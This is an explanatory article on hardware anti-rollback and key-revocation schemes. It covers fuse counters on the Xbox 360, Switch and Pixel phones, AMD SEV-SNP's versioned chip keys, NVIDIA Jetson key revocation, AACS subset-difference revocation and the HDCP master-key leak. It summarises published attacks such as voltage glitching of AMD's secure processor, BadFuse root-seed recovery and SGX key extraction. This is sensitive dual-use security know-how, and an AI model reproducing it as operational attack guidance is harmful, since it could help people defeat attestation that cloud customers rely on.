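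The findings of Philipp Mao, Mathias Payer and their colleagues still applied to at least one Xiaomi phone some time later. *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk by 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, described an attack on a fully updated Redmi Note 11. The phone still accepted a vulnerable version of a trusted application that Xiaomi had already fixed. The speakers exploited that version together with another flaw to reach the processor's highest privilege level. They presented the attack as a way for owners to regain control of their phones, which normally run only the maker's code in the protected area even after the owner has unlocked everything else.

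### Fuse counters on the Xbox 360 and Switch

Microsoft was using fuses to block old firmware on the Xbox 360 by 2007. According to Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a page by hobbyists who document the console, Microsoft first planned to burn fuses only for updates that fixed critical flaws, but then decided to burn them with every update. The console had room for about 80 such updates.

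The startup software contained a number that had to match the fuses, or the console wouldn't start. Microsoft had encrypted this part of the software with a key unique to each console but hadn't signed it with its private key. Owners who had already extracted their console's key could therefore decrypt the software, change the number to match the fuses and run an older version. A second counter protected a program that ran earlier in startup. Microsoft had signed that program, so changing its number would invalidate the signature, and even owners who knew their console's key couldn't run an older version of it.

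Some Xbox 360 owners kept the counter from rising by removing one small component. Burning a fuse takes a higher voltage than reading it, and the console's processor got that voltage from a circuit outside the chip, which didn't work without the component. More recent chips can make this harder. The RP2350 microcontroller generates the voltage internally, and Caliptra's boot ROM reads at least one of its counters back after burning it to check that the increase worked.

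The Xbox 360's rollback counter can't stop an attack on the latest firmware. In February 2025 a hacker released an attack on the November 2019 version, which was still the newest in October 2025, according to Free60's *Bad Update Hack*. Owners can use the attack without downgrading, and Microsoft can't block that version without first releasing a replacement.

Nintendo also uses fuses on the Switch. *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* (blog.jonlu.ca, 2018) explains that each firmware version requires a certain number of burned fuses. If the console has more, it doesn't start. If it has fewer, it burns the missing ones and then starts, without first checking that the new version works.

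The first firmware expected one burned fuse and version 10.0.0 expected 13, according to a list by jonluca. Version 21.0.0 expected 22, according to the data file for *FuseCheck*, a hobbyist program. The 2018 article put the total number of fuses at 32, which would leave ten unburned. The total may be higher, since Switchbrew's *Fuses* lists two groups of fuses used for this purpose.

A boot ROM flaw from 2018 lets Switch owners skip the console's check of its rollback fuses. They then have to use the flaw at every start, and the console won't wake from sleep because it checks the fuses again. ReSwitched, a group of Switch hackers, considers it infeasible to get around the fuses by modifying the hardware, because they are inside the processor. It also says there is little reason to skip the check, since people usually downgrade to reach a version with an exploitable flaw, and an owner who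 can skip the check already has full control.

### The cost to honest owners

People may want to return to an older version because a new one drains the battery, breaks a graphics driver or removes a feature they liked, as Android Authority points out. With a fuse counter, no one who installs the update can go back.

Google's May 2025 update raised the rollback counter on the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series, and Google warned that these phones would no longer start older builds of Android 15. The May 2026 update did the same to the Pixel 10 series for older builds of Android 16.

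Even people who didn't want to downgrade could lose the use of their phone. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices*, the download page for Pixel firmware, explains that after the update one slot holds the new version and the other still has the old startup software. If the owner later installs something that fails to start, the phone falls back to the other slot, rejects the old software there and can't start at all. Google raised the counter only after the new version had started, which protected against that version failing but not against a later installation failing. Google advises installing the full update a second time, so that both slots hold software the phone will accept. The problem mostly affects developers and hobbyists who install firmware by hand.

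The risk is greater because people outside Google can't always repair a phone in this state. According to Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026), Google's staff have recovery tools for such phones, but owners can't get them and have complained about this for years.

OnePlus had a worse reception in January 2026, when enthusiasts found that its new firmware could make phones unusable if owners reinstalled an older version. The affected models reportedly included the OnePlus 13 and 15. According to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), the company told the press that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would allow them again in its next routine update. Owners whose phones had stopped working had to contact customer support.

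Calling this temporary is odd if the phones had burned fuses, as earlier coverage reported. OnePlus couldn't restore the fuses, but it could release the older software again with a higher security version number. That would bring back the old features, along with any old flaws the company hadn't fixed.

These complaints are probably part of why phone makers are reluctant to raise counters. A data-centre operator with thousands of identical chips would have a similar worry, since one bad release that couldn't be rolled back could stop all of them from working.

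### When the fuses themselves come under attack

A chip can also misread its fuses, or an attacker can read secrets that the maker stored in them. Raspberry Pi tested both risks with a public challenge for its RP2350 microcontroller, offering $10,000 to the first person to recover a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded within the first month, so the company extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and doubled the prize. It then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each, according to its *Security through transparency*. All four attacks required physical access to the chip.

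The entry from the security firm IOActive read the RP2350's memory directly. This memory uses *antifuses*. Programming a bit punches a hole through an insulating layer. The hole is too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope, and sellers of this memory had claimed that reading it physically was virtually impossible. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that cutting out and imaging each bit of a 256-bit key with the best available microscope would cost more than half a million dollars.

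The IOActive team instead scanned the exposed memory with a beam of charged particles. Programmed and unprogrammed cells hold the charge differently, so their brightness differs in the image. After practising on blank chips, the team needed one target chip, about a day to prepare it and a few hours on the machine. As demonstrated, the method can't fully separate two neighbouring bits and shows only whether at least one is set. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as a pair of bits with opposite values, so that all pairs look alike.

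An attacker who can read a chip's fuses is a serious problem for keys stored in them but much less so for a rollback counter, which isn't secret. The attacker gains nothing by learning that the minimum version is 12. To run version 11, the attacker has to make the chip read a lower number.

Two of the other results come closer to that. Aedan Cullen found that after a brief loss of power, the fuse memory could return the last value read from it instead of the correct one. Raspberry Pi's check for power faults read a known test value, which the memory could then keep returning in place of the security settings. That value turned debugging back on, so the chip started unprotected although its fuses were intact. The security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired separately, also corrupted values read from the fuses by applying electromagnetic pulses early in startup.

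Neither of them tried to lower a rollback counter, but a counter in the same kind of memory would be exposed to the same sort of error. Caliptra's recommended layout might help a little. It keeps three copies of each fuse and treats the bit as set if any copy reads 1, so an attacker would have to make all three read 0. CHIPS Alliance chose this layout because worn or faulty fuses are much more likely to read 0 than 1. It's unclear how well it would protect against someone who can disturb the whole memory at once, as Cullen did.

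Raspberry Pi had no way to protect chips already sold from Cullen's attack and expected to correct the flaw in a later revision. Another entrant, Kévin Courdesses, used a laser to make the chip check the signature of one piece of software and then run another. That flaw had no fix on existing chips either.

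## Keys tied to the firmware version

A rollback counter stops a chip from running old firmware. The alternative is to let old firmware run but give each version its own key for signing attestations. An attacker who takes over version 4 then can't get the keys for newer versions, so a verifier that requires version 5 will reject the attacker's attestations.

Tying keys to the firmware version avoids most of the trouble with fuse counters. The chip has no fuses to use up, and an owner who dislikes a new release can go back to the old one. But it protects only people who check which version the chip is running. The old firmware still runs with all its vulnerabilities, and an owner who never has to prove the version to anyone loses nothing by staying on it.

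AMD uses keys tied to the firmware version in its EPYC server processors, and Intel has a comparable process for its own processors. Researchers published attacks on AMD's scheme, or on the fixed key it replaced, in 2019, 2021 and 2026, so there is a fairly good record of which attacks these keys can withstand.

### The fixed key

AMD developed its scheme for cloud computing. A cloud customer rents a virtual machine, a software computer that shares a physical server with others. The server's operator can normally read everything in the virtual machine's memory. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts that memory with keys the operator can't access. A small separate processor on the same chip, called the secure processor, manages these keys and signs attestations for customers.

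In this setting, the cloud operator is the hostile owner and fully controls the server's main software and the flash chip that stores the secure processor's firmware. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's design treats the operator's software as hostile but makes one large exception, requiring customers to trust the operator not to attack the chip physically.

Each first-generation EPYC chip (Naples) had a single *Chip Endorsement Key*, derived from a secret in its fuses and valid for the life of the processor. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) found a flaw in how the secure processor checked signatures on its own firmware. AMD had fixed the flaw in newer releases, but Naples chips would still start the old ones. The researchers went back to a flawed release and extracted the keys of three processors. As proof, they signed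 the title of their paper so anyone could check the signature against AMD's certificates.

Installing the fix did not invalidate a stolen key, because the new firmware used the same one. The key also didn't have to come from the customer's server. An operator could buy one EPYC processor, extract its key and use it to falsely certify ordinary machines that had no encryption. Buhren and colleagues suggest a commercial motive. Encryption prevents an operator from keeping a single copy of memory pages that are identical across customers, so an operator who faked it would save on memory while charging extra for the protection.

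Customers on fully patched servers were also at risk if they allowed the operator to move their virtual machines between servers. A dishonest administrator could use the stolen key to pose as a genuine destination server and decrypt a virtual machine's memory.

AMD told the researchers that an update could set fuses to change which key the chips used to check firmware, locking out all earlier releases. The researchers examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Even if it had, keys stolen before the change would have remained valid. The researchers concluded that no software fix could repair Naples, and proposed that future chips derive their endorsement key from both the chip's secret and the firmware's version numbers.

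### The hash chain

AMD adopted a similar idea in SEV-SNP, an improved form of SEV that it introduced with the third EPYC generation, Milan. The new key is the *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key* (VCEK). It relies on a *hash function*, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out the details by taking the firmware apart. Each chip has a secret root seed, T(255). Hashing it gives T(254), hashing that gives T(253), and so on down to T(0):

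T(i−1) = Hash(T(i))

Each firmware release has a security version number v between 0 and 255. At startup, the boot ROM hashes the root seed 255 − v times to reach T(v). It gives the firmware two values and then blocks further reading of the root seed until the next restart:

- K(v) = Hash(eight zero bytes followed by T(v)), which leads to the key for the firmware's own version
- T(v−1), which leads to the keys for older versions

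When v = 5, the boot ROM hashes the root seed 250 times and passes on K(5) and T(4). The firmware can make K(4) from T(4). It can also hash T(4) to get T(3), make K(3) from that, and continue down to K(0). To make K(6) it would need T(6), which it could get from T(4) only by reversing the hash twice. Someone who breaks version 5 completely can therefore sign as any version from 0 to 5, but not as version 6.

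| Version running | Times the boot ROM hashes the root seed | Keys the firmware can make | Keys out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | 0 | 1 to 255 |
| 5 | 250 | 0 to 5 | 6 to 255 |
| 6 | 249 | 0 to 6 | 7 to 255 |
| 255 | 0 | All | None |

Firmware numbered 255 doesn't receive the root seed itself, but it can make every key, which is just as good for an attacker.

AMD lets newer firmware make the keys for older versions because, after an update, its key server needs time to issue certificates for the new version. According to Asad and colleagues, the chip can meanwhile run the new firmware and sign with the old version's key. This is harmless because it can only make the firmware look older than it is.

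Asad and colleagues also write that knowing the key for one version doesn't help anyone compute the key for another. This is true of the finished signing key, because the chip makes it from the seed in a further one-way step. But an attacker who controls the firmware also has the seeds and can use them to make the older keys.

### Several components and one verifier

The secure processor's boot loader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode each have their own version number, so AMD links a chain for each component. The boot ROM works down the first chain to the boot loader's version, and the resulting K(v) becomes the top of the next chain. This continues through the last component.

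The eight zero bytes keep the chains separate. Without them, the final seed would depend only on the total number of hashes. A chip with boot loader version 5 and firmware version 3 would get the same seed as one with version 4 of both, so a customer couldn't tell the two apart.

An attacker who controls an old boot loader can still choose any version number for the components that start after it. Buhren and Krachenfels noticed that this produces valid keys for an outdated boot loader combined with firmware and microcode at version 255. They don't consider it a vulnerability, because the outdated component has more privileges than the ones it starts, and its own flaws could expose these secrets anyway. But it means the verifier has to check every component's version number.

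To check an attestation report, the verifier reads the chip's identity and the listed versions, gets AMD's certificate for that chip and those versions, and checks the signature. If a report from version 5 firmware lists version 6, the signature doesn't match the certificate. If it lists version 5, the signature is valid, and the verifier has to reject the report because the firmware is too old. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to set a minimum version, since a valid signature proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware.

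AMD now publishes minimum firmware versions when it fixes a flaw. In 2026 researchers described Fabricked, an attack in which the operator misdirects data inside the processor during startup to get around SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the SEV firmware versions that customers should require: 29 on Milan, 28 on Genoa (fourth generation) and 5 on Turin (fifth generation). AMD took a similar approach to a flaw that let a server's administrator load malicious microcode. Customers can confirm from the attestation report that the server has the fix.

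Keys tied to the firmware version restore security for cloud customers without rollback fuses. An operator can keep the old firmware, but will lose every customer who checks the version.

### The voltage fault of 2021

A version number is only a field in the firmware file. The boot ROM relies on it because AMD has signed the file, so the scheme depends on the signature check.

Buhren, Krachenfels and two colleagues in Berlin defeated that check by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage during startup. The boot ROM then accepted firmware that AMD hadn't signed. The attack didn't depend on a programming mistake, and it worked on all three processor designs that supported SEV at the time: Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3.

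On Zen 1 and Zen 2, the researchers obtained the fixed endorsement key. On Zen 3, the design used in Milan, they could give their own firmware the version number 255. The boot ROM treated it as the newest possible release, started the hash chain from that number as AMD had designed it to, and provided the seeds for every version.

The equipment cost about $42. Preparing the Zen 3 server took less than four hours. A small controller then repeated the attack automatically until it succeeded. With the best settings, the attack took 13.5 minutes on average on the Zen 1 processor and 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3 processor.

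In the cost formula, m was therefore a few hours of work, but a dishonest cloud operator needed to attack only one chip. Customers usually don't know which processor they will get, so the operator could buy one, extract its seeds and use them to sign for any number of unprotected servers. An owner who had to account for 10,000 particular chips would have to repeat the work 10,000 times, because each chip has its own seed.

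TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* describes a proposed workaround in which cloud providers would compare each key with a list of keys from their own processors. Buhren confirmed that it would work, but said customers would have to trust the provider. That limits its value, because attestation is meant to make such trust unnecessary. AMD declined to comment on the proposal. It had acknowledged the original findings to the researchers but made no official statement about the attack.

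AMD excludes physical attacks from what SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. After researchers placed a device between an AMD processor and its memory to spy on encrypted data, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. DDRop, a September 2026 attack on both Intel's and AMD's memory protection, uses a device of this kind that costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

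The exclusion is defensible for a large cloud company with guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, but much harder to accept if the chips' owner wants the restrictions to fail and can open the servers in private.

### Tying the key to the code

Buhren and Krachenfels proposed replacing the version number with a hash of the firmware itself. This follows a scheme called the *Device Identifier Composition Engine* (DICE), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. Each stage of startup measures the next stage before running it and mixes the result into the secret it passes on:

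next secret = KDF(current secret, Hash(next stage's code))

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way calculation that makes new keys from a secret.

Under DICE, the voltage fault could still make the chip run the attackers' firmware. But that firmware would have a different hash from anything AMD had released, so the chip would derive a key that AMD had never certified, even if the attackers set the firmware's version number to 255.

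DICE also allows recovery from an ordinary bug. An attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware after the chip has measured it gets that release's genuine key. The fixed release has different code and therefore a different key, so verifiers can stop accepting the old key.

This would be less convenient for AMD. Any change to the code, even one unrelated to security, would produce a new key. A verifier would need a list of acceptable releases because hashes have no order, so it couldn't just require version 5 or higher. New firmware also couldn't produce an old release's key, so a chip could no longer sign with the old key while waiting for a new certificate. Shen and Qin (2026) add in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that AMD couldn't issue several releases under one security version number, as it can now.

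Buhren and Krachenfels thought DICE was the stronger design but said they couldn't fully judge whether it suited AMD without knowing the firmware's requirements. DICE also has the same weakness as the hash chain, because anyone who obtains the initial secret can calculate the key for any code, including code the chip isn't running.

### Milan's boot flaw and AMD's first repair

In November 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of its Milan processors. AMD had encrypted some of the secure processor's firmware and signed the encrypted files. The boot ROM checked the signature but not the decrypted result, so an attacker who interfered with the decryption could turn a correctly signed file into different code. The decryption also depended on a key shared by every Milan chip.

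The public record of the flaw, CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021), classifies it as insufficient verification of data authenticity. AMD released no technical details, and for more than four years it was unclear whether anyone could exploit the flaw. Shen and Qin, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed that it was exploitable with an attack they called MilanLaunchy.

AMD couldn't correct the boot ROM on chips it had already sold. Milan also has no rollback protection for the boot loader, so an operator can reinstall an old one and bring back the flaw. In response, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the boot loader's version number, starting with firmware package MilanPI 1.0.0.3.

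Shen and Qin consider this repair cryptographically sound. An attacker could run any code on the secure processor, but only by starting from the old boot loader, and the boot ROM would then provide seeds for the lowest version. The attacker could not obtain the keys for any later version, so a customer who required a newer boot loader was safe even though the server's boot ROM was permanently broken.

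AMD's result was better than Nintendo's with the Switch, whose boot ROM flaw gave hackers permanent full control. But AMD had an easier task, because it only had to keep outsiders from being deceived about what a chip was running, while Nintendo had to control what the console ran.

### How Milan lost its root seed

The repair depended on old firmware being unable to access the root seed. AMD had blocked firmware from reading the seed's fuses after the boot ROM finished with them, but Shen and Qin found that it hadn't blocked writes. Separate circuitry handles writing, and AMD's boot loader uses it to let server makers burn their own settings.

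Code running under an outdated boot loader could alter the chip's most sensitive fuses. The researchers found two independent ways to exploit this, which they call BadFuse. One made the chip trust their own signing key, so it accepted their firmware as version 255. The other recovered the root seed without reading it directly. AMD had designed error checks for the seed that would have made the second method much harder, but they were switched off.

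DICE would have defeated the first method, because the chip would have measured the researchers' firmware and derived a key that no certificate matched. It wouldn't have stopped the second method, because that required write protection in the hardware.

Unlike the voltage fault, this attack runs entirely in software, so an operator can carry it out through a server's management interface without opening the case. SEV-SNP is therefore supposed to withstand it. Shen and Qin have published their code, so other attackers no longer have to pay F, the cost of finding the break.

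Breaking old firmware exposes only the keys for that version and earlier ones, so keys tied to newer versions remain secure. But anyone who has the root seed can sign as any version, including one that AMD hasn't written yet, so raising the version number again doesn't help. AMD can put a new seed only into a new chip. For a chip already sold, the only remedy is to stop trusting its key, which requires knowing that someone has extracted it.

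### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because an attacker would first need MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. Their paper reproduces the reply in an appendix.

AMD's bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) covers only the boot flaw. AMD describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack isn't possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards.

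This is correct about the newer firmware, but the operator chooses which firmware the chip starts. The 2021 fix still allowed the old boot loader to run, but stopped it from being used to forge a newer version's attestation. BadFuse makes that forgery possible again. The fact that the attack combines two flaws is therefore a poor reason to leave the second one unfixed.

The bulletin also covers the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX series. These workstation processors have the same flawed boot ROM but no version-bound keys, so AMD can only recommend preventing unauthorised changes to the flash chip. EPYC owners who don't use attestation are in much the same position. Shen and Qin warn that someone in the supply chain could install malicious firmware on either kind of machine before delivery, and that the machine would still start normally.

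### Later processors

Genoa and Turin, based on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs, don't have Milan's boot flaw. Their firmware includes a signed hash of the decrypted code, which the chip checks before running the code. Shen and Qin tested the missing write protection only on Milan, so it is unclear whether the later chips also lack it. Even if they do, an attacker would need another way to run code on the secure processor.

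In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) credited Shen with reporting a further attack, which could let someone with physical access run code on the secure processors of Milan, Genoa and Turin. AMD considers the attack outside what SEV-SNP is meant to withstand, but had already released fixes for the main server models in November and December 2025. The bulletin doesn't mention the root seed, but if the fuses on Genoa and Turin also lack write protection, an owner with physical access might be able to extract the seed by reinstalling firmware without the fixes.

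AMD marks this fix with a bit in the attestation report, but on Milan it did not change the boot loader's version number, which weakens the bit as evidence. An attacker who can run code in an unpatched boot loader with the same number has the same keys as someone who installed the fix, and could sign a report with the bit set. That would repeat the 2019 problem with the unchanging key on a smaller scale. It makes little difference on Milan, where software can already expose the root seed, but it shows why a security fix should come with a new version number.

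Another attack, Mior, became public in November 2026. The Hacker News reports that an operator who controls a server's startup software can use it to read and change a customer's virtual machine, and to fake the signed report of what software the machine is running. AMD has listed new SEV firmware and plans to give server makers the complete platform update in December. If Mior doesn't expose the root seed, customers should be able to block the attack by requiring the new firmware version once their providers have installed it.

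## Revoking signing keys and individual devices

Because no update can make a leaked key secret again, the defender has to get everyone who relies on the key to stop accepting it. How hard that is depends on whose key it was.

Every chip of a given model trusts the maker's signing key. To revoke that key, the maker has to change what each chip accepts, and a hostile owner can resist by keeping the change off the chip. A device key belongs to a single player or processor, and outside parties trust it, such as a studio encrypting a film or a verifier checking an attestation. They can stop trusting the key without the owner's cooperation, but first they have to find out which key leaked.

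### Spare signing keys

NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers that other companies build into robots and similar products. Each company installs its own signing keys. NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation* explains that the Jetson Thor model has room for 16 public keys, numbered 0 to 15, and that the company installing them can revoke any except the last.

Suppose keys 0, 1 and 5 leak. The company writes a row of 16 bits, one per key, and sets the bits for the leaked keys. With key 0 on the right, the row is 0000 0000 0010 0011. The company puts this row into new startup firmware and signs the firmware with a key numbered above 5, such as key 6, because the chip can revoke only keys numbered below the one in use. If the company signed with key 2 instead, the chip would revoke keys 0 and 1 but still trust key 5.

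Thor keeps two copies of its startup firmware and won't revoke a key that either copy still needs to start, so revoking the leaked keys takes two installations. The first replaces the idle copy. Once the device has restarted from that copy, the second replaces the other one, and the chip revokes the leaked keys at the next restart.

This is a sensible precaution for a robot maker, but it also lets a hostile owner easily refuse the revocation. An owner who has one of the leaked keys can leave the idle copy unchanged or skip the update altogether, and the chip will keep accepting firmware signed with that key.

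The Jetson Orin has only three keys and accepts firmware signed with any key it hasn't revoked, so a thief can use a stolen spare key even if the company has never signed anything with it. NVIDIA also tells companies to turn on Orin's rollback protection, because running older software could undo the effect of revoking a key.

On both models, the last key cannot be revoked. If a company has revoked all the others and the last one leaks too, its chips will accept firmware signed with the leaked key for as long as they work. The company is then in the same position as the PC makers whose Boot Guard keys leaked. Letting it revoke the last key would be worse for most customers, because the chip would then accept no firmware at all.

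Spare keys also give somewhat less protection than their number implies. A thief who gets the permanent key doesn't need any of the others. If the company stores all its private keys in one place, a single break-in can expose all of them, and the thieves who robbed MSI took several at once.

According to Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*, a device without a network connection can switch only to keys that the factory installed. Each spare key takes up memory. A public key for ML-DSA-87, a signature method meant to resist quantum computers, takes 2,592 bytes, compared with 133 for a common older type, so sixteen of the larger keys would fill about 41 kilobytes. To save space, the chip can store only a fingerprint of each key, which is 64 bytes long on Orin, and read the full key from the firmware file.

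### Excluding one player out of billions

AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, revokes individual players. Nobody can change a disc after the factory has pressed it, and many players never go online, so only new discs can reliably carry messages to players. Each disc has a header containing its *title key*, which decrypts the film. The header must let every player except the revoked ones recover this key.

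Encrypting the title key separately for every working player would take billions of entries. AACS uses a method called *subset difference*, which needs far fewer. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) describes the method. *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm* (Bhattacherjee and Sarkar) says its use in AACS has made it the most popular scheme of its kind.

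The method arranges all players at the bottom of a branching tree. With eight players, it looks like this:

```
                A
        ┌───────┴───────┐
        B               C
    ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐
    D       E       F       G
  ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐
  1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

If someone extracts player 3's keys, subset difference needs only one entry to encrypt the title key for the other players, because it has a key for "everyone under A except player 3". A simpler scheme that gives each branch its own key would need three entries: one for C (players 5 to 8), one for D (players 1 and 2) and one for player 4.

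Every player except player 3 must be able to calculate that key. Each possible combination of group and exception has its own key. That is far too many keys for a player to store, so players calculate them from a smaller set of secret numbers called labels.

The AACS authority picks a random label for A. A one-way function G then turns the label at any point of the tree into three outputs:

G(label) = (label of the left branch, key, label of the right branch)

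The middle output is the key for "everyone under A except those below this point". The authority repeats this for the smaller groups under B, C and so on, using a new random label for each.

Each player gets the labels of the points just beside its own path down the tree. For group A, player 3 gets the labels of C, D and player 4. For group B, it gets those of D and player 4, and for group E, only that of player 4. Player 3 also stores one key for discs that revoke no players, which brings its total to seven secrets.

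When a disc revokes player 3, player 6 starts from its group A label for B, calculates the label for E, then the label for player 3, and from that the key. Player 4 already has the label for player 3. Player 3 can't calculate that label from the labels for C, D or player 4, because it would have to run the one-way function backwards.

Revoking both 3 and 6 takes two entries, "everyone under B except 3" and "everyone under C except 6". Revoking 1 and 3 takes three, because the header has to cover C, player 2 and player 4 separately. For r revoked players, Naor and colleagues give a maximum of 2r − 1 entries, and their simulations averaged about 1.25r. If the tree has N places, each player stores

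½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1

secrets. This formula gives seven for eight players, and the number doesn't change as the authority revokes more of them. With about 2.1 billion places (2³¹), the two methods compare as follows:

| | One key per branch | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets stored in each player | 32 | 497 |
| Entries to revoke 1 player | 31 | 1 |
| Most entries needed to revoke 1,000 players | About 21,000 | 1,999 |

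The real AACS tree seems to differ slightly. *AACS*, a series of blog posts from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, notes that every disc its writers had seen listed the same 512 keys. A reader explained that AACS divides the big tree into 512 smaller ones. By the reader's calculation, a player then stores only 253 secrets, but a disc needs 512 entries even when it revokes no players.

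Headers can still run out of space. Naor and colleagues calculated that the 3 megabytes reserved on a DVD Audio disc allowed about 10,000 revocations under the scheme those discs used, and 250,000 under subset difference. Part of the gain comes from excluding whole branches. If a manufacturer's players are all on one branch, a single exception can revoke them all.

A revoked player still plays every disc pressed before its revocation, because the headers on those discs don't change.

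### HDCP and the published master key

HDCP protects the video signal on the cable between a player and a screen. It also had a list of revoked devices. New discs delivered this list to players so that the players would not send video to those devices.

In the original version, each device had a public 40-bit identifier containing exactly 20 ones, along with 40 secret keys. When two devices connected, they exchanged identifiers, and each added up those of its own keys that the other's identifier selected. Both got the same total, because the licensing authority had calculated every device's keys from one symmetrical table of 40 by 40 secret numbers. If M is the table and a and b are the two identifiers, the total is

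a · M · b = b · M · a

In September 2010 someone published the table, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. From then on anyone could calculate working keys for any identifier. There are about 138 billion identifiers with 20 ones, so a pirate whose device appeared on the revocation list could give it another. The pirate could even copy the identifier of a popular television, and then the authority couldn't block the pirate without also blocking an honest customer.

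Cryptographers had warned in 2001 that the keys of about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct the table, because all the keys were related by simple addition. Subset difference doesn't have this weakness. Attackers who combine the keys from any number of players still can't read a new disc that revokes all of those players. But the AACS authority holds central secrets of its own, and losing them would be about as bad as what happened to HDCP.

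### Finding the player that leaked

An attacker who publishes a player's keys shows the authority which player to revoke. In another post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series, J. Alex Halderman describes how the attacker can avoid this by keeping the player's keys and publishing only title keys. Every working player gets the same title key from a disc, so a published title key doesn't show which player it came from, but it decrypts only one title.

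Alternatively, the attacker can run a website where people upload disc headers and get title keys back. Cryptographers call this a *decryption oracle*. The authority can investigate such a site by uploading fake headers, a form of *traitor tracing*. The site needs only the header, so the authority doesn't have to press any discs.

In the example with eight players, suppose the site uses the keys of player 3. The authority uploads a header that only players 1 to 4 can read, and the site returns the title key. The authority then uploads a header for players 1 and 2, and the site fails to return the key. A third header, for player 3 alone, succeeds and identifies player 3 as the source of the keys. Each test halves the number of suspects, so 31 tests would be enough for 2.1 billion players.

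Pirates can complicate this by combining keys from several players. Naor and colleagues developed a method for testing a captured decoder that contains such a mixture. The tester replaces the title key with random data for one group of players after another and measures how often the decoder still works. A sudden drop points to a group with a leaked key. The tester splits that group in two and repeats the process until it either identifies a player or finds a header that honest players can read but the decoder can't. If keys from t players have leaked, the improved version of the method needs at most 5t − 1 groups at once.

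The method assumes that the tester can reset the decoder after each attempt, so it can't detect the tests and shut down. This is reasonable for captured software, which the tester can copy and restart, but a website can record every request. Readers of Halderman's post suggested that the site could answer only headers that match those on real discs, or wait until several users had submitted the same one. Halderman thought that combining a few keys would only slow the authority down, but acknowledged that the published proof relies on strong assumptions. Halderman also pointed out that an attacker can restrict who uses the site, which may keep the authority out.

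AACS can also trace attackers who share only films or title keys, using a feature called *sequence keys*. Some short stretches of a film come in several versions, and different players decrypt different ones, so a copy helps identify which players could have made it. But in the months after the early AACS breaks, Ed Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's series that no disc the writers had seen used the feature.

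The authority also made little use of the 512 keys in its headers. Each player could calculate exactly one of them, so when a hacker called Arnezami published one, it narrowed the source to about 0.2% of all players, or roughly 4 million places in a tree of 2.1 billion. That key also decrypted every disc then on sale. If the authority had varied the keys from disc to disc, Arnezami would have had to publish many of them, and each would have narrowed the source further. Felten called the omission a mystery. Some readers explained it by saying that everyone already knew the hackers were using two software players for Windows.

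### One machine's key on any number of impostors

With a pirated film, the authority knows that a key has leaked but not which one. With a forged attestation, the verifier can usually see which key signed the report, because it needs that key's certificate, but nothing in the report shows that the key has leaked.

*SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, 2020) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine using only software. The key belonged to Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which runs small programs in encrypted areas of memory called enclaves. The researchers could use the key to make an ordinary program pass as a genuine enclave.

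They also found that privacy can make a leaked key more damaging. In SGX's anonymous mode, nobody could connect a signature to a particular machine, so one leaked key could sign for a whole group of millions of processors. Intel didn't recommend this mode by default, and it planned a processor update to stop the leak.

The memory-bus attacks of 2025 exploit a flaw that no update can correct. Server processors encrypt the data they write to memory, but they always turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. Earlier SGX processors for PCs used stronger encryption, but it could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Switching to the weaker encryption raised the limit to a terabyte.

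Two of the attacks became public in the autumn of 2025:

- *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an *interposer*, a small board between the memory module and the server, to record encrypted data as it passes. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and extracted an SGX attestation key.
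- *Battering RAM*, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, actively redirects memory accesses, so the attacker can read and change protected data. KU Leuven put the cost of its module at under 50 euros. The researchers published everything needed to build one, according to SecurityWeek.

Both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. On 28 October the WireTap group and another colleague published *TEE.fail*, which extended the method to DDR5 and the processors that use it. In *Poster*, a short conference summary, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain how they got a key by watching the machine sign a single report.

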